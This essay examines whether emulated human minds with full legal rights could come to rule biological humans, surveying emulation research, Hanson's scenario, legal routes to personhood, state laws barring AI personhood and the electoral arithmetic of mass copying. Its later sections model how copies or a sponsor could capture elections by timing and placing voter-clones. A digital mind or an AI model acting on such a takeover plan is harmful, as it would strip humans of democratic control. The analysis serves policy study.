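# Whether Emulated Minds with Full Legal Rights Could Gain Political Power over Biological Humans

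## What emulated minds are and why they might come to rule

An emulated mind, or whole brain emulation, is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. No human emulation exists, but economists, philosophers and futurists have asked since the 1990s how emulations would change society. One worry is that emulations with the same legal rights as everyone else could come to outnumber, outspend or outpace biological humans, and then decide the laws that both groups live under.

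### From a brain to a program

According to the economist Robin Hanson's *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), making an emulation would take three technologies: a scanner that captures brain tissue in fine spatial and chemical detail, a model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a fast, highly parallel computer. If the models are fitted to the scan and connected in the pattern of the original brain, the resulting program should respond to a question or a job offer as the person would have.

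*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the present methods of brain emulation. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living brain. After the animal dies, they fix the tissue chemically, slice it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, image every section under an electron microscope, and trace each neuron through the images with software and human proofreaders. This produces a connectome, a wiring diagram of which cells connect to which. The diagram does not show how strongly a connection acts or how readily a cell fires, so modellers fit those values to the recordings, or infer them where no recordings exist. Finally, they run the model, ideally in a simulated or robotic body, and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

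They also distinguish emulation, which matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, from simulation, which matches them by any means. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it will probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would remember the event or report that it had no memory of it. The political argument concerns emulations in this strict sense, minds that keep a person's memories, loyalties and judgement in new situations.

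Brain emulation research is still working on the fruit fly. In September 2026 an international consortium published the largest whole-brain map so far, covering the 166,700 neurons of a male fly's central nervous system. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The largest human sample that Zanichelli and colleagues list is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and they report that nobody has yet recorded a whole brain neuron by neuron in any organism, even a worm. Simulations are much bigger than the maps because their builders fill in wiring that has not been mapped. A 2025 model of the mouse cortex has nearly ten million neurons and draws on reference databases of cell types and connections, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built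 a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that a team at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain in 2024, at 1/120 of real speed, but extrapolated the connections from a coarse MRI scan. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed a complete fly emulation in a virtual body, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had not released the new part of its work. After the September map set off a wave of online fly demonstrations, the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault examined them in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

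Estimates of how long the remaining work will take differ by many decades. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. The median respondent gave roughly a 40% chance that the structure of a preserved brain could even in theory yield a working emulation, and expected the first human emulation around 2125. Only about one in thirteen of the people invited replied, so these medians are uncertain. The Asimov Press essay, written after a year of research on the question, predicts a human emulation within the next few decades. The political argument doesn't depend on the date, but it does depend on emulation being possible, which many neuroscientists doubt.

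### Copying, speed and running cost

An emulation would be about as clever as the person it came from. Its unusual political weight would come from being software.

Emulations differ most plainly from biological humans in that they can be copied. A copy run on blank hardware starts with the same memories and habits as the existing emulation, and the two then diverge as their experiences differ. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) calls all the copies of one original a "clan", though "copy clan" is clearer. With enough computers, a firm could train one emulation for a job and then run a million copies of it, whereas raising a new biological adult takes most of two decades.

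Adding processors makes an emulated mind run faster because the work of simulating a brain can be divided among them. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would experience a subjective year in under nine hours, and 4,000 subjective years between two elections held four years apart.

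Low running cost is the property with the least evidence. Hanson assumes that emulations will be cheap and reasons from there. The Fudan simulation used 14,000 graphics processors to reach 1/120 of real speed, with far fewer connections per neuron than a real brain has. If speed scaled with the number of processors, running it in real time would have taken about 1.7 million of them. If costs stayed near that level, only governments and billionaires could afford emulations, which would then have little political importance. The argument therefore depends on computing becoming cheaper by several orders of magnitude.

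If the computing power needed to run an emulated mind rises in proportion to its speed, copying and speed compete for the same hardware. Hardware that runs one mind at 1,000 times human speed could instead run 1,000 minds at human speed, or a million at a thousandth of it. The total amount of thinking is the same in each case, but the number of minds differs enormously, which is awkward for any system that gives each person one vote. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a Scientific American guest post about Hanson's book, bases its concern on the combination of copying and speed, which could turn a single uploaded brain into a vast population of very fast thinkers.

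### Two meanings of "originals"

The fear that emulations might rule their originals can mean two things. In the strict sense, an original is the one biological person whose brain was scanned, and the fear concerns her own copies' power over her. The questions are then who keeps the house, the savings and the name when several minds remember owning them, and whether a clan of thousands of copies could overrule its one biological member. The broader fear is about biological humans as a group, most of whom would never have been scanned.

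In the narrow version, where an emulation rules over the person it was copied from, there is often no original left to rule because the scan is destructive. Zanichelli and colleagues describe mapping a connectome as inherently destructive, and Hanson expects the first human scans to be destructive too. Whether the scanned person has died is disputed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-author Carl Shulman hold in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that an emulation can count as survival, much as waking from a coma does. On their view, the scanned person has left the biological population and joined the emulated one.

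Researchers may yet find a method that spares the original person. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports on a review by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues, who discuss "digital twins" that stay linked to one living person through repeated measurements. Their proposed twin would combine detailed maps of small regions with statistical estimates and whole-brain imaging. Stanford also plans to train a digital twin of the human brain on data that scientists would collect over five years, although The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) raises doubts about the plan's usefulness and feasibility. Under the strict definitions, a twin with most of its fine wiring filled in from statistics looks more like a simulation than an emulation. If this method did produce an emulation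 of a living person, the two would have a real dispute over who owns the house and the savings, but courts already settle such disputes between individuals. Rule over a whole population is a harder problem, and Hanson's scenario shows why people take it seriously.

### Hanson's scenario

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap and, as a baseline, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He then uses standard economics and other textbook science to work out what follows. He says he is describing a likely world, not recommending it.

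The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double roughly every month, because factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines, so a shortage of labour would no longer hold back growth. He bases this estimate on how long factories take to reproduce their own mass and on how growth sped up across the foraging, farming and industrial eras. Monthly doubling would multiply output by about 4,000 in a year.

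The typical emulation in this world runs at about 1,000 times human speed. Hanson explained on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that such a mind experiences something like a century in the time the economy takes to double. By then it is too inflexible to compete with younger workers, so it retires. Employers want the best workers and can copy them without limit, so most emulations descend from the few hundred most productive humans. The book's figure is that 1,000 clans earn most of the wages. Competition among so many copies pushes pay down to little more than the cost of existing.

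In Hanson's scenario, biological humans can't earn a living in competition with emulations, so they all retire and live on investments. He is fairly optimistic about this, because a portfolio that grows with the economy would turn a modest stake into a comfortable one within months. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he said emulations would live in a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". He also advised people to secure assets or insurance beforehand, which implies that those with neither would be in trouble.

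Sources disagree about whether emulations would let retired biological humans keep their money. In his 2012 talk, Hanson pointed out that working people today could kill the retired and take their savings, but don't, partly because doing so would threaten institutions that everyone else relies on. The Scientific American post argues that such capable minds would find a way to take the income, leaving biological humans dependent on their charity. Neither view is supported by more than an analogy. The analogy with pensioners looks like the weaker of the two, because today's workers expect to retire themselves, whereas emulations don't expect to become biological humans. However, emulations do expect to retire to slower speeds, so they might want a general rule that protects slow minds.

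Hanson assumed that other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. On the podcast, he extrapolated from researchers' own estimates of past progress that human-level AI was two to four centuries away. AI has since advanced much faster than that, so his assumption now looks less plausible. The podcast's host, Jim Rutt, argued that ordinary software would get there first and leave little reason to build emulations for work. Hanson replied that emulations need only be the best at a substantial share of jobs for his scenario to hold in those jobs. That is fair, but if they are the best at none, they would not see the explosive population growth or most of the wealth he predicts. Emulations with voting rights could still vote, and could still copy themselves if they could pay for the hardware.

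### The argument in four premises

The politics in Hanson's scenario is chiefly that of the emulations' own cities, where he thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate. Getting from there to rule over biological humans takes further steps. Set out in order, they are:

1. Emulations receive full legal rights, meaning those of an adult citizen: liberty, property, contract, access to courts, reproduction, the vote and public office.
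2. Their numbers, wealth or speed let them decide political outcomes, so that law and government follow their wishes when others object.
3. Their moral views differ from those of biological humans, and they act on the difference.
4. No rule and no physical dependence stops them.

If all four hold, biological humans end up living under laws that emulations choose, and those laws express the emulations' morality.

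Bostrom and Shulman don't put the argument this way, but some of their propositions, which they offer tentatively, bear on each premise. They hold that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status whatever they are made of, which is the usual starting point for the first premise. On the second, they say that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. They also warn that unregulated evolution would let the values of whatever reproduces fastest override those of existing electorates, which supports the third premise. Their remarks on the fourth count against it. They argue that equal moral status doesn't require identical treatment in every respect, that the law might limit the political power of copies that someone had made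 illegally in bulk, and that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind. They use "digital mind" to mean conscious or otherwise morally significant software of any origin, including emulations.

Any one of numbers, wealth or speed would be enough to establish the second premise, so a sceptic has to rebut all three. The third premise could be false even if the others are true, in which case emulations would hold office but pass much the same laws that biological humans would have passed. All four premises are predictions, and someone could accept them all and still deny that being outvoted wrongs anybody.

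The premises are also less independent than they look in a numbered list. The same legislature would grant the rights in the first premise and write the rules in the fourth, and it would consider the second when doing both. Legislators who could see that unlimited copying would cost them the next election might well grant emulations liberty and property but not the vote. This assumes they have time to think about it, but Hanson told MIT IDE that the change, once it appears, could happen within five years, about the length of one parliamentary term.

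## How emulations could gain full legal rights

Legislatures can grant some of an adult citizen's rights without others, though the first premise treats them as one package. In most countries, children, foreign residents and companies can own property and go to court but can't vote in national elections. An emulation could likewise get only some of these rights, and the risk to biological humans would depend on which ones.

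### Which rights carry power over others

Freedom from harm and due process mostly protect the emulation that holds these rights. Protection from torture, or from deletion without a hearing, gives it no say over other people's taxes. But if nobody may delete a copy, every new copy is permanent, and someone has to keep paying for its hardware and electricity.

The rights to vote and hold public office give power over others directly. Property and contract rights give it indirectly, by letting their holder hire people, buy companies and fund campaigns. The right to reproduce gives political power only if it includes unlimited copying, because an emulation could then produce adults who already share its opinions, whereas a biological parent's child may well grow up to vote differently.

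In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the philosopher makes a related distinction between rights of personhood and political rights. A person keeps rights of personhood, such as the right not to be killed unnecessarily, in any country. Political rights belong to members of a particular community and include the rights to live there, return there and take part in its decisions. Sebo also distinguishes stakeholders, whose interests a government has to weigh, from participants, who help to make its decisions. People disagree about whether animals could ever be participants, but an emulation plainly could be, so anyone who wants to limit it to being a stakeholder needs a reason other than incapacity.

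*Michael Anissimov reports from Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons* (Anissimov, 2008) describes an early proposal, a model code by the law professor Gene Natale. Natale would give artificial persons of human intelligence every right of a natural person except the rights to bear arms, vote, hold public office and reproduce. He would also keep them out of combat and law enforcement, except as advisers. He thought humanity would accept nothing more generous, and the audience objected. His exclusions cover most of the rights that carry power, but not property rights, so an emulation could still buy the company that employs half a town.

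### Equal status for equal minds

Bostrom and Shulman claim that minds with the same functions and conscious experience have equal moral status, whatever they run on (the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination) and however they came into existence (the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination). A mind that started as a file would therefore have the same moral status as an equivalent mind that grew in a womb.

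Both principles apply only to beings that match humans in functions and experiences, so they support emulations more strongly than other digital minds. Nobody can yet show that a chatbot has a human's experiences, and it plainly lacks some human functions. A sceptic can therefore accept both principles and still hold that we owe the chatbot nothing. A working emulation has the original's functions by definition, so the sceptic has to deny that it has experiences, usually on the ground that only living tissue can be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, but they leave most of the defence of this claim to other work. Someone who disagrees with them about consciousness can endorse both principles without contradiction.

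The ontogeny principle has the larger political consequences. At first, two copies of one emulation differ in little besides when and how they started. Anyone who accepts the principle and grants moral status to the first copy can't deny it to the ten-thousandth because of that copy's origin.

Bostrom and Shulman mention possible exceptions to equal status, though these barely weaken an emulation's claim. The philosopher Mary Ann Warren thinks relationships can raise a being's status, as with pets and babies, but she also holds that certain psychological capacities are enough by themselves, and an emulation would have those. The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives weight to how close a being's creation came to producing a typical human, and an emulation's creation began with an actual human.

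Moral status is a much weaker argument for the right to vote than for protective rights. Bostrom and Shulman think the principles matter most for preventing digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste", and they accept that a politically workable settlement may require limiting the principles. They also think that easy copying may justify separate rules on reproduction. Their argument therefore strongly supports the protective rights but leaves open whether emulations should be allowed to vote or to copy themselves without limit. Whether denying them the vote would be unjust is a separate moral question.

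### Persuading the voters

A legislature might grant emulations rights because enough voters thought emulations deserved them. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts in February and March 2025 about the prospects of digital minds in general. Eighteen studied digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy and 7 were professional forecasters. Most of the rest were philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The questionnaire, *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios Jan 2025* (2025), counted a human brain emulation as a digital mind if it could experience what a biological human experiences.

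The median expert gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 50% probability that one will exist by 2050. The survey then asked about public opinion ten years after the first digital mind appears:

| Share of biological adults who will... | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| believe that digital minds exist | 60% |
| want basic protection from harm for them | 50% |
| want civil rights for them, such as self-ownership | 30% |

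Only a tenth of respondents expected a majority to favour civil rights for digital minds. The question did not cover the right to vote separately, which would presumably attract less support than self-ownership. The experts gave a median probability of 70% that at least 10,000 digital minds would by then be consistently demanding civil rights.

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously. The forecast also fits emulations imperfectly, because respondents were asked to answer the questions about public opinion as if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system built by 2040. Respondents thought brain simulations were the type of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, with a median of 88% compared with 70% for machine learning, but gave them only a 15% chance of being the first digital minds. If they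 are right, emulations will arrive in a society that has already spent years arguing about the rights of AI, and laws written for chatbots may apply to them.

The public is currently sceptical that AI systems could be conscious. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments in which 3,455 participants imagined dealing with future AI systems, some of them indistinguishable from humans. On average, participants rated even the most advanced systems about as conscious as an ant and far below a chimpanzee, though many ratings were very low and some were very high. Ratings rose if experts vouched for the system, if it had a body, or if it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. They rose most when the AI had gradually turned from a human into a machine while keeping its memories. People would therefore be more inclined to see an emulation as conscious than other software,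 but their initial belief in AI consciousness is low.

An emulation's own testimony might not convince strangers. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which GPT-4, instructed to simulate sentience, barely changed the beliefs of participants, who thought it was pretending. An emulation's husband would instead be judging whether it was the person he had lived with for thirty years. At a 2008 colloquium, the bioethicist Wendell Wallach suggested that robots might first obtain legal rights through marriage, because a human partner would have a direct interest in securing them. This seems more plausible for emulations than for robots, because some emulations would have been married before they were scanned.

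People may also protect beings whose consciousness they doubt. PRISM's *Lucius Caviola*, a page about an interview with the researcher, mentions economic games in which participants refused to "harm" AI systems they explicitly believed were not conscious. That reluctance could lead to support for protective rights, but it falls far short of wanting such systems to vote alongside humans.

Many voters might prefer to prevent emulations rather than decide what rights they should have. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that 38% of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported banning it. A person can consistently hold both views, but on those figures, politicians will find it easier to win a majority for preventing emulations than for giving them the vote.

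### A court ruling or a business reason

Courts could recognise emulations as legal persons without majority support. A judge might decide that the word "person" in an existing statute or constitution already covers them. An emulation would be an unusually strong plaintiff because it could claim to be a citizen who has undergone a drastic medical procedure and wants to keep the rights she already had.

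Lawyers have made parts of this argument about cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. At the 2008 colloquium, the attorney John Didon pointed out that courts had already accepted brain death in place of a stopped heart as the standard for death, and argued that the standard could change again as technology improves. He also argued that the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects liberty, covers the rights of preserved people, and that state legislatures should not decide those rights.

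A cautious judge could let an emulation sue over an assault without changing electoral law, since companies are already legal persons without a vote. A ruling that the scanned person had survived as the emulation would be much harder to limit, because a citizen who survives an operation keeps her passport and her vote. Such a ruling would grant nearly all of a citizen's rights at once, and later governments would find it difficult to take them back after people had built careers and families that depended on them. The first emulations would probably be few and expensive, so judges might see little danger in recognising them.

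Commercial convenience is perhaps the easiest route to legal rights. People who hire emulations would want to enforce contracts with them and sue them for cheating. One of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that humans would give AI systems rights unless humans benefited too, and suggested rights of contract, property and tort (the right to sue for injury) as a bargain that could help both sides. People could accept such a bargain without agreeing on whether emulations are conscious. Emulations with these rights could become rich, although they would still be unable to vote.

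### Which copy owns the house

A court that accepted that a person can survive as an emulation would immediately have to deal with copying. Suppose a married woman with a house, a mortgage and a passport has a scan that leaves her alive, and the clinic then runs one copy of her. Both remember signing the mortgage. In 2008 Mike Perry, who works for the cryonics organisation Alcor, raised a version of this problem when he asked whether anyone could expect an accidental duplicate to accept deletion and, if not, who would own what.

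Philosophers disagree about whether a person could survive as a copy, so courts have no settled answer to draw on. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) cites a survey of philosophers about a teletransporter, a thought experiment in which a machine destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Of those who answered, 40.1% considered this death and 35.2% survival. Even among cryonicists, who hope to be revived, only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

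The law would have to choose whether a copy inherits the original's legal position, shares it with the original, or starts without it.

| The copy... | House and savings | Marriage | Debts | Citizenship | Power over a living original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inherits | go to the copy | goes to the copy | go to the copy | goes to the copy | It could evict her |
| shares | belong to both | binds both | bind both | covers both as one citizen | Each could commit the other |
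| lacks | stay with her | stays with her | stay with her | stays with her | None at first |

Inheritance works tolerably when the scan is destructive and only one copy runs. The emulation resumes the person's life, much as a patient does after surgery, and the heirs do not inherit yet. If the original is still alive, strict inheritance would take all her property, so a legislature would more likely divide the estate. But with nine copies and equal shares, she would own only a tenth of her own house, and the copies could sell it if a sale needed only a majority of the co-owners.

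Martine Rothblatt, who hosted the colloquium, proposed treating copies of a mind as the same mind, with one vote between them, until someone proved otherwise. A copy that wanted independence would have to persuade two "cyber-psychologists" over regular meetings, after which a court could issue an order of "cyberbirth". As an alternative, she suggested a process lasting several years, like immigration. She answered the complaint that this would be slow by pointing out that growing up and naturalisation are slow too.

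Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, for instance over intellectual property or reputation. The law already holds a woman responsible for what she did decades ago, and two new copies may resemble each other more than she resembles her younger self. Sharing rights would limit the number of votes, but a copy that could act in the original's name could borrow against her house, and she might be held responsible for its crimes.

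If the copy starts with nothing, the original's property is safe, but the copy would wake up remembering thirty years of work and own neither the savings from that work nor the computer it runs on. The computer's owner could dictate terms to it. After a destructive scan, this rule would treat the scanned person as dead and pass the estate to the heirs. Cryonicists have looked for ways around the same problem. Didon suggested long-lived trusts that would hold a preserved person's assets and disinherit any beneficiary who challenged the arrangement. Lori Rhodes, who organised the colloquium, drafted a certificate of revival and proposed a separate death certificate for a "reversible" end of life. An emulation's lawyers could adapt all of these.

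Private agreements could settle much of the property question. If the woman signs a contract before the scan that divides her estate among herself and any copies, every copy will remember having agreed to it. But she can't confer citizenship by contract. If every copy inherits it, anyone with enough hardware can add adult citizens without an official's approval. If no copy does, a country could fill up with wealthy, stateless residents. The rules on houses and marriages determine what a copy can do to its original, but the rule on citizenship matters more to everyone else. Hardware that crosses borders would complicate citizenship further. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Sebo, asked whether an AI system made in the United States and copied to China would become a Chinese citizen.

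### Laws that bar AI personhood

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 that declare AI systems non-conscious, deny them legal personhood or include related provisions. Four states have enacted such bills. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) dates Idaho's law to 2022, North Dakota's to 2023 and Utah's to 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026, after votes of 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026.

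The sponsors were mostly thinking about chatbots and the companies that sell them. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) quotes Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, as saying that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". He wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for a car crash. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports that a 2025 Ohio bill by Thaddeus Claggett would classify AI systems as "nonsentient entities" and bar them from owning property, managing bank accounts, serving as company executives or marrying. Neither man mentioned uploaded people in explaining his bill.

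On a broad reading, such laws would cover emulations, because an emulation is thinking software that people built. Claggett wanted no question about the legal status of AI, "no matter how sophisticated". An emulation's lawyers would reply that its intelligence isn't artificial, because it belongs to a natural person who now runs on different hardware. They could add that a law meant to stop people from shifting blame to chatbots was never meant to take away a citizen's legal identity.

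The outcome would depend heavily on how each law defines artificial intelligence. A functional definition, such as any computer system that performs tasks requiring human intelligence, would include emulations. A definition that covers only systems trained on data might exclude them, although opposing lawyers could argue that fitting an emulation's parameters to brain recordings is a form of training.

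The reasoning behind the Idaho and Utah laws is less favourable to emulations than their sponsors' remarks about tools. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, finds that legislators in both states define legal personhood by genetics. An emulation has no DNA, so it would not qualify. The article objects that this theory can't account for corporations, which both states recognise as legal persons, and an emulation has a better genetic claim than a corporation, since human genes built the brain it came from. Wesley Du Charme, a psychologist at the 2008 colloquium, had suggested treating human DNA as one item on a scored checklist, alongside speech, emotion and claims to personhood. No single item would decide the case, so an emulation could lose the points for DNA and still pass.

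The lopsided votes are some of the best available evidence of how legislators would respond to emulations today, though the votes were about AI in general. The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* reports that the White House intervened against a Missouri bill that would bar AI personhood. This probably had little to do with sympathy for digital minds, because the bill would also ban harmful deepfakes, and the White House had opposed AI bills on other subjects in Florida and Utah.

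The Idaho, Utah and North Dakota laws prevent government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. But a later legislature can repeal them, and a federal court ruling that emulations are persons under the Constitution would override them, so The Regulatory Review overstates their effect when it describes them as closing the question of AI personhood permanently. An emulation could also move, needing only a data centre in a friendlier state or country and one government willing to treat it as a citizen.

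## How copying could decide elections

If every copy inherits its original's citizenship, emulations could win elections by getting enough copies onto the electoral roll by polling day, even if they were no richer, cleverer or faster than biological humans.

### Equal votes and a digital majority

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that a digital population could grow exponentially, because anyone with spare hardware can copy software exactly and quickly, and manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn enough to pay for it. This growth could continue until it met some other limit. Population changes that would take biological humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. If those minds are political equals, widely accepted democratic principles give their enormous majority control of the government,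 including transfer payments and property law.

This claim is about what political equality would require if the numbers came out that way, and it doesn't show that they will. It also doesn't depend on the rest of Shulman and Bostrom's paper, which is mostly about super-beneficiaries, their term for beings that get far more well-being from a given resource than a human can. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper conflates the two ideas, since outnumbering humans is no evidence that each digital mind uses resources more efficiently. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the voting argument, which depends on how many voters there are.

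In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), the law professor Ryan Calo describes the same conflict under the US Constitution. He imagines a machine that claims to be self-aware, and nobody can refute it. The machine cites Skinner v. Oklahoma, a Supreme Court case that describes procreation as a basic civil right, and argues that it can procreate only by copying itself. Its copies then ask to count towards representation in Congress, and eventually to vote. Calo calls this the "Copy or Vote Paradox", because the government would have to take away one right or the other. He doubted that machines would ever think like people. The paradox fits an emulation better than it fits his machine, because the scanned person held both rights before the scan.

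Copying could shift representation before any copy voted. Congress divides House seats among the states by number of residents, including those who can't vote. A state that hosted ten million copies without the vote might gain seats after the next census, and its biological voters would choose who filled those seats.

In the 2020 argument, emulations win elections because there are so many of them and they vote for what they want. Bostrom and Shulman later pose a choice between modifying one person, one vote and regulating the mass production of minds, in response to a different danger. If copies reliably support whatever cause they were made for, whoever orders them wins, and that could be a biological human with a fortune and one like-minded emulation to copy. In that case, most biological humans would still lose control of their government, but to another biological human.

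Restrictions on copying could apply to humans as well as machines. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could make a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a biochemical reactor, governments would limit the practice, since it would soon bankrupt any welfare system. If people could duplicate themselves, they expect constitutional changes to stop elections from being decided by who could afford the most "voting-clones", perhaps by making the creator share her vote with them. This seems right about what legislators would want, but it assumes they act before the copies become a majority and can vote the restriction down.

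### How long a majority would take

Suppose a country has 200 million biological voters, roughly the size of the American electorate, and 1,000 emulations. To match the biological voters in number, the emulations would have to multiply 200,000-fold, which takes about 17.6 doublings. If their number doubles every month, as Hanson expects the emulation economy to do, they will pass 200 million in about 18 months. If it doubles every year, they will need about 18 years. If it doubles every 15 years, as the world economy does now, they will need about 260 years.

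The growth rate therefore matters far more than the starting number. Starting with one emulation instead of 1,000 would add only ten doublings, which would take ten months at the fast rate.

Exponential growth also leaves little time to respond. With monthly doubling, the emulations number about 4 million after a year, or 2% of all voters, too few to worry most politicians. They make up 14% after 15 months and 57% after 18. A legislature that waited until copies were 2% of the electorate would have less than six months to change the rules before they became a majority, and constitutional amendments often take longer than that. With yearly doubling, it would have between five and six years.

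### Winning without a majority

A group that votes together can decide an election long before it outnumbers everyone else, because the other voters' votes partly cancel out. In the simplest model, each of *n* other voters chooses between two candidates by flipping a fair coin. The gap between the candidates then has a standard deviation of √*n* votes, which is 1,000 votes for a million voters. A bloc of 2,000 loses only if the others favour its opponent by more than 2,000 votes, or two standard deviations. That happens about 2% of the time, so a bloc with about 0.2% of the votes wins about 98% of elections.

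In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the coin-flip model on American and European election results and rejected it. Under the model, a candidate's share among a million voters would rarely be more than a tenth of a percentage point from 50%. Actual shares vary far more because voters react to the same recession, scandal and candidates, so their votes shift together. In *On Penrose’s Square-root Law*, the mathematician Werner Kirsch models another shared influence, a strong church that sways how people vote.

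Gelman and his co-authors mention a simple improvement, in which the chance that a voter picks one party is itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of, say, five percentage points. They consider even this too limited to describe real elections, but it changes the result enormously:

| Other voters | How they vote | Typical margin | Bloc that wins 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Independent coin flips | 1,000 | 2,000 |
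| 1 million | Shared swing of 5 points | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 200 million | Independent coin flips | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| 200 million | Shared swing of 5 points | 20 million | 40 million |

Every row assumes that the two candidates start level. With the shared swing, the bloc of 2,000 wins only 51% of the time. The bloc needed also grows in proportion to the electorate, so a large country is much harder to capture than under the coin-flip model. This matches the main finding of Gelman and colleagues that a single voter's chance of deciding an election is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, not to its square root.

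A bloc of 40 million emulations would be only a fifth the size of the biological electorate, but under rapid growth it would soon be as large. Starting from 1,000, the emulated population would reach 40 million after 15.3 doublings and 200 million after 17.6. If it doubled monthly, emulations would become a majority only about ten weeks after they were first able to swing close elections.

Blocs matter more when growth is slow, when the electorate is small, or when a sponsor can read the polls. A sponsor who can make copies quickly can wait until a race looks close, then make enough to cover the gap and the likely polling error. Biological voters could respond by organising their own blocs. Gelman has calculated elsewhere that, in a simple model, the best bloc size for its own members is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or about 1,400 in an electorate of a million.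 He also argues that groups will keep forming and breaking up such coalitions to maintain their influence. Copies would have an advantage if they reliably stayed together, which depends on how quickly they diverge.

However, the second premise requires more power than the ability to swing a close election. If biological voters are split evenly between two candidates, a bloc of emulations can decide the winner, but half of the biological voters will have wanted that candidate. To overrule most biological voters, the bloc needs many more votes. If 80% of 200 million biological voters opposed a law in a referendum, emulations would need more than 120 million votes to pass it. A smaller bloc could still get unpopular laws through by bargaining, as small parties in coalition governments sometimes do, but its partners would have to answer to their own voters.

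In any country that counts votes by district or state, the effect of copying also depends on where the copies live. Gelman and his co-authors give the example of four jurisdictions with 12, 9, 6 and 2 electoral votes. Any two of the largest three make a majority, so the one with 2 votes can never affect the result, even if ten million copies registered there. A few thousand copies might decide the election if they lived in the jurisdiction with 6 votes and its voters were closely divided. A sponsor would therefore rent server space in a closely divided jurisdiction whose votes could change the result.

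### The price of a manufactured vote

Nobody knows what an emulated voter would cost. Shulman and Bostrom consider it plausible that digital minds will need less income than biological humans, because computers keep getting cheaper while housing and transport don't. The Effective Altruism Forum post objects that they give little argument for this and cite no source. The figures below are therefore illustrations. They multiply an assumed hourly cost of running one copy at human speed by the time the copy has to exist before it may vote:

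| Running cost per hour | 20-day wait | One-year wait | 18-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $48,000 | $876,000 | $15.8 million |
| $1 | $480 | $8,760 | $158,000 |
| $0.01 | $4.80 | $88 | $1,600 |

If each copy cost $1 an hour to run and the wait were 20 days, the bloc of 200,000 in the table of margins would cost $96 million, which a rich candidate could afford. The bloc of 40 million would cost about $19 billion, which a few billionaires and many governments could afford. Current technology is far more expensive. Even at $1 per processor-hour, running the Fudan simulation in real time through a 20-day wait would cost over $800 million.

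A sponsor who only wants to win would often find advertising or lobbying cheaper than the sums in the table. But those sums are for copies that do nothing except wait. A copy that earns digital subsistence, the income that just covers its hardware, energy and upkeep, costs its sponsor nothing. A firm that copied one good accountant a million times to fill a million jobs would add a million voters without spending anything on politics. If emulations can find work, a digital majority is more likely to arise from hiring than from a plot, and the cost of a vote would not prevent it.

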